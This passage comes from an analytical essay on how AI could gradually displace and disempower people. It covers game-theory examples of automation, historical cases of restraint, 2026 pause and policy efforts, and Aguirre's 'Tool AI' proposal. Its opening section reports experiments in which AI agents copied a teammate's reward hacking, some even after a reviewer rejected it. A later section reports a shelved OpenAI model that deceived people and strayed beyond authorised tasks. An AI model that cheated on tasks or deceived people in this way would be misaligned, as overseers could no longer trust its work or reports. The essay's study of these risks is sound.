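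There is also evidence that behaviour can spread among agents after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

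This is the kind of copying that Hendrycks's argument requires, and developers did not choose it. But the agents were imitating what they had just read, which is not a lasting change in the models. A company could delete the shared record and start again.

None of these tests measured how much an AI values human survival. An agent that never cheats on a coding task might still build a data centre on the last good farmland if its owner asked for one. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody knows what unambitious people would do with the universe, because they have never had the chance to run it. Today's AI systems have never had to choose between their goals and a city's food supply. Their conduct is some evidence of how well developers can train them, but very little evidence of how they would behave with that much power.

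### Successors as descendants

Hanson questions whether it would be so bad for AI to replace humanity. He thinks of future AIs as descendants, or "mind children", a phrase from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Every generation is replaced by one with different values, and a villager from the year 1000 would find much of modern life shocking. People's biological descendants may eventually become just as strange. If people can accept that, Hanson sees little reason to reject successors that people made and that learned from human culture.

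This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who objects only to the future belonging to something unlike us. It is a poor answer to the production web, in which living people run out of food and water. Parents who are glad to leave the world to their children don't expect the children to starve them. Hanson doesn't propose that either. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of copied human minds, he expects ordinary people to retire comfortably on their investments, at least for a while.

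His view also depends on whether the successors can feel anything. Human descendants will presumably enjoy their lives, however odd their values seem to us, but nobody knows whether AI systems have feelings. If they don't, no one in a galaxy full of them would benefit from inheriting it.

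## Could governments and companies hold back the replacement of people?

People would be much harder to crowd out if they never gave AI their jobs and decisions. According to premise 4, they will hand these over, because a firm, army or state that holds back will lose to a rival that doesn't. Whether this happens depends on how much each side gains by going first, and on whether anyone can change those gains.

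### Two companies and a fine

Suppose two freight companies each have to decide whether to replace their staff with AI agents. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit first.

| | Second keeps its staff | Second replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps its staff | 10 and 10 | 2 and 15 |
| First replaces them | 15 and 2 | 5 and 5 |

In a simple example, two competing companies each earn 10 if both keep their staff. If only one automates, it can undercut its rival and take most of the customers, so it earns 15 and the rival earns 2. If both automate, competition passes most of the savings on to customers, and each earns 5. Each company earns more by replacing its staff, whatever the other does, so both automate and end up with 5 instead of 10.

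A large enough fine changes the result. If replacing staff costs a company an extra $6 million, automating earns it $9 million instead of $10 million when its rival keeps its staff, and loses it $1 million instead of earning $2 million when its rival automates. Both companies then keep their staff. With a $4 million fine, a company earns more by automating if its rival keeps its staff, but less if its rival has already automated, so one company automates and the other doesn't. The fine's effect also depends on detection, so a $20 million fine works only if the regulator catches more than a quarter of offenders.

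The companies could also restrain each other if each promised to keep its staff for as long as the other did. A company that broke this promise would gain $5 million in the first year but lose $5 million in every later year, because its rival would automate too. Breaking it therefore makes financial sense only if the company values next year's profit at less than half of this year's. But the arrangement requires a small number of companies that can see what the others are doing, and a start-up that never had any staff can ignore it. The threat of retaliation also fails if the rival would go bankrupt before it could automate.

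AI developers have a similar problem, because a company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

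Rewards for restraint have the same effect as fines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which recruits choose the company with the better safety practices and its rivals then copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice concerned. This is one executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. It would do much less for freight clerks, because few customers would pay more to keep them employed.

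The table may even overstate the companies' reasons to hold back, because its figures make both better off if neither automates. If automation doubled the demand for freight, each might earn 12 after replacing its staff, and they would have no reason to agree on restraint. The clerks would still lose their jobs, but they aren't players in this game, so protecting them would take a government or a union.

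Armies have more reason than companies to agree to limit their use of AI. An army that lets AI decide when to fire reacts faster than its rival, but if both do this, a software error could start a war that neither wants. However, no higher authority can penalize an army that breaks the agreement.

### When restraint has held

The best-known attempt to stop machines from replacing people failed. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that threatened their trade. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers had more success with the Swing Riots, which began in 1830 and targeted threshing machines. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines were never again used as widely as before the riots. Farm labour was cheap, so a threshing machine saved a farmer little money,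 and many farmers were not eager to defend it.

Laws and contracts have sometimes protected jobs for much longer. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949, which keeps attendants in work. A station in another country can't undercut one in New Jersey, and the extra cost to each driver is small. In 2025, a few months after a three-day strike closed their ports, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment. Shipping companies can't easily move a port, so the dockworkers could do them a lot of damage by striking.

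Arms treaties depend heavily on whether countries can see what their rivals are doing. In 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that are hard to hide. The limits lasted until Japan left the system at the end of 1936, though the navies competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

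Governments and companies hold back more easily when they give up little by doing so. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it helped that the few producers could sell substitutes. Armies have chosen not to create genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible, as Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, admits that attempts to stop a major power from getting a technology it strongly wants have a poor record.

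By these standards, limiting the most powerful models is difficult but possible, because only a few companies train them, in data centres that are hard to hide. Limiting what employers do with AI is much harder. Millions of firms can replace staff without anyone outside noticing, and a firm that is barred from automating its call centre can hire a foreign company that has automated its own. But local law can protect jobs that have to be done where the customer is, such as nursing, as New Jersey law protects petrol attendants.

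### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how societies would react. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading, all of them make matters worse. Jedlička thinks their account treats people as onlookers, because in it displaced workers never organise in ways that change the outcome and public backlash never forces governments to change course.

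A widely believed forecast of superintelligence might provoke the conflict or regulation that prevents it, just as a rumour can bankrupt a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of AI become strong enough to redirect its development. He cites early signs such as hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the 2023 strike by American film and television writers, who won rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to fare differently. The European Union, for example, may absorb the shock with less conflict than the United States because it has stronger job protection and social security.

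Historians would probably agree with Jedlička's main point, since large changes in how people earn a living have rarely gone unopposed. But much of people's power to resist comes from being able to withhold their work. The writers could hold up productions for 148 days because the studios had no other good source of scripts. A studio with AI that wrote equally well could have waited them out. Jedlička concedes that governments can suppress revolts, and that societies that corrected themselves in the past may fail to do so against AI more intelligent than people.

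So if the critique is right, it matters when people react. If Korinek and Suh are right that wages can rise until shortly before they collapse, most workers will have little reason to protest while they still have the power to. Professionals who lose their jobs early could be an exception, and Jedlička expects them to organise better than displaced workers did in the past.

Institutions may also lose the ability to object before they see any need to. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that move from one visible emergency to the next until they no longer employ anyone who studies slower dangers. An agency that has let AI make its decisions for years may have no staff left who can make them. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a procedure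 for contesting AI decisions. Those figures depend entirely on the assumptions of a short theoretical paper, so they are of little use as a forecast. The mechanism is more believable, because people do lose skills they stop using.

### What governments and companies have tried

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, was the attempt that most directly addressed the replacement of people. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Its list of concerns begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment". But the signatories had no power to impose a ban, and the one they proposed would still allow AI that could do most office jobs but did not far exceed the best humans.

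A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but his plan is about model safety. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then seeking an understanding with authoritarian governments.

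On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees away from advancing its models' capabilities. Its current models remain available, so any employer that was replacing staff with them can continue.

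The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, estimates that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this slightly too low, but points out that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Another of Amodei's ideas would have a larger effect. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The group's estimates are:

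| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 4 weeks for automating nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | 3.5–5 months for automating nearly all white-collar work |

These medians come from the group's own model and have wide uncertainty. The longest wait also assumes companies apply it to every small improvement. Even so, the last two rows show that a safety measure can delay the replacement of people as a side effect. A delay of a few months would help someone close to retirement but make little difference to a student choosing a career.

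OpenAI went further in one respect by holding back a finished product. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did badly in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The episode shows that a leading company will accept a short delay for safety, but making models safer may put more jobs at risk. Employers can leave an agent unsupervised only if it reliably stays within its task, so safer agents make better replacements for staff.

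Public agreements have also concentrated on models. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. On the same day, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. Six countries and ten companies signed an even weaker agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither agreement restricts whom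 an employer may replace.

In terms of the game, both agreements improve detection but add no fine. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the evaluators Amodei wants. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous models, which partly answers the objection.

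Companies that try to agree on restraint may be breaking the law. On 18 September, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case rests largely on public statements from 12 September, when OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's first essay. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that work on safety did not have to wait for one.

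The suit concerns the pace of AI development, but its reasoning would apply even more clearly to the two freight companies. If they agreed with each other to keep their staff, they would be protecting their profits at their customers' expense, which competition law exists to prevent. But American law exempts most agreements that employers reach with unions through collective bargaining, so the dockworkers could win by contract protections that the port operators could not safely have arranged among themselves. Governments are also free to impose limits. The plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

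### Building tools only

Aguirre proposes a more permanent limit. He distinguishes three properties of an AI system: how independently it acts, how wide a range of tasks it covers and how well it does them. People are unusual in combining all three, and a machine that also combined them could replace people outright. He would therefore stop companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once, at least until someone can show that they can be controlled. Companies could still build what he calls "Tool AI", such as a superb medical adviser that doesn't act on its own, or a self-driving car that can only drive.

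Part of the plan is a limit on compute. No model's output could depend on more than $10^{27}$ operations in total, and no system could run faster than $10^{20}$ operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The chips would help to enforce this. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, and could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. A regulator could also check where a chip was by timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Restraint usually needs a small number of players, and this plan has that because very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

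The other main part is strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its system does, even if no one can prove carelessness. Suppose an autonomous system would earn a company an extra $5 million a year but had a 3% chance each year of causing $200 million in damage. The expected cost is $6 million a year, so the company would do better without it. But a company worth only $50 million could pay no more than that, so its expected cost would fall to $1.5 million a year and it would go ahead. Aguirre would therefore make everyone responsible for the system liable for the full amount, and in some cases hold executives personally responsible.

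The limits on compute already look too loose. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is half of Aguirre's cap on total operations, and Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of the cap to train. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the cap would have to fall from $10^{27}$ operations to about $3 \times 10^{25}$ within two years to keep capabilities constant. Aguirre expects the limits to need tightening and says they may eventually become irrelevant. He also admits that developers can move abroad to escape a national ban, and that a highly capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. For these reasons, he wants China and the United States each to decide against superintelligence and then verify each other's compliance.

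Lifland also thinks an agreement with China is necessary, because making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would miss out on great benefits. They disagree partly about how long safety research needs, which nobody can reliably estimate.

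Aguirre thinks tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. That is doubtful in any field where AI working alone gets better results than a person using it. The loss of economic growth could be far larger. An economy that doubled every 26 months, as Binder calculates for full automation, would be about 25 times as large after ten years, while one that grew by 5% a year would be 1.6 times as large. A country that kept to tools while its rivals did not would soon be unable to defend itself, so the proposal makes sense only if the other powers agree to do the same and keep to the agreement.

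Even a successful agreement would protect people's influence more than their jobs. A tool that only read scans would be legal and could still replace most radiologists. Doctors and managers would still make the decisions, however, which would protect them from a loss of influence that redistributing money can't fix.

In March 2025, when general-purpose agents were new, Aguirre warned that withdrawing a system is extremely difficult once people have started using it. Companies now rely on these agents. A law that allowed only tools would have to take away coding agents, and many of OpenAI's researchers say they would rather lose colleagues than lose theirs.
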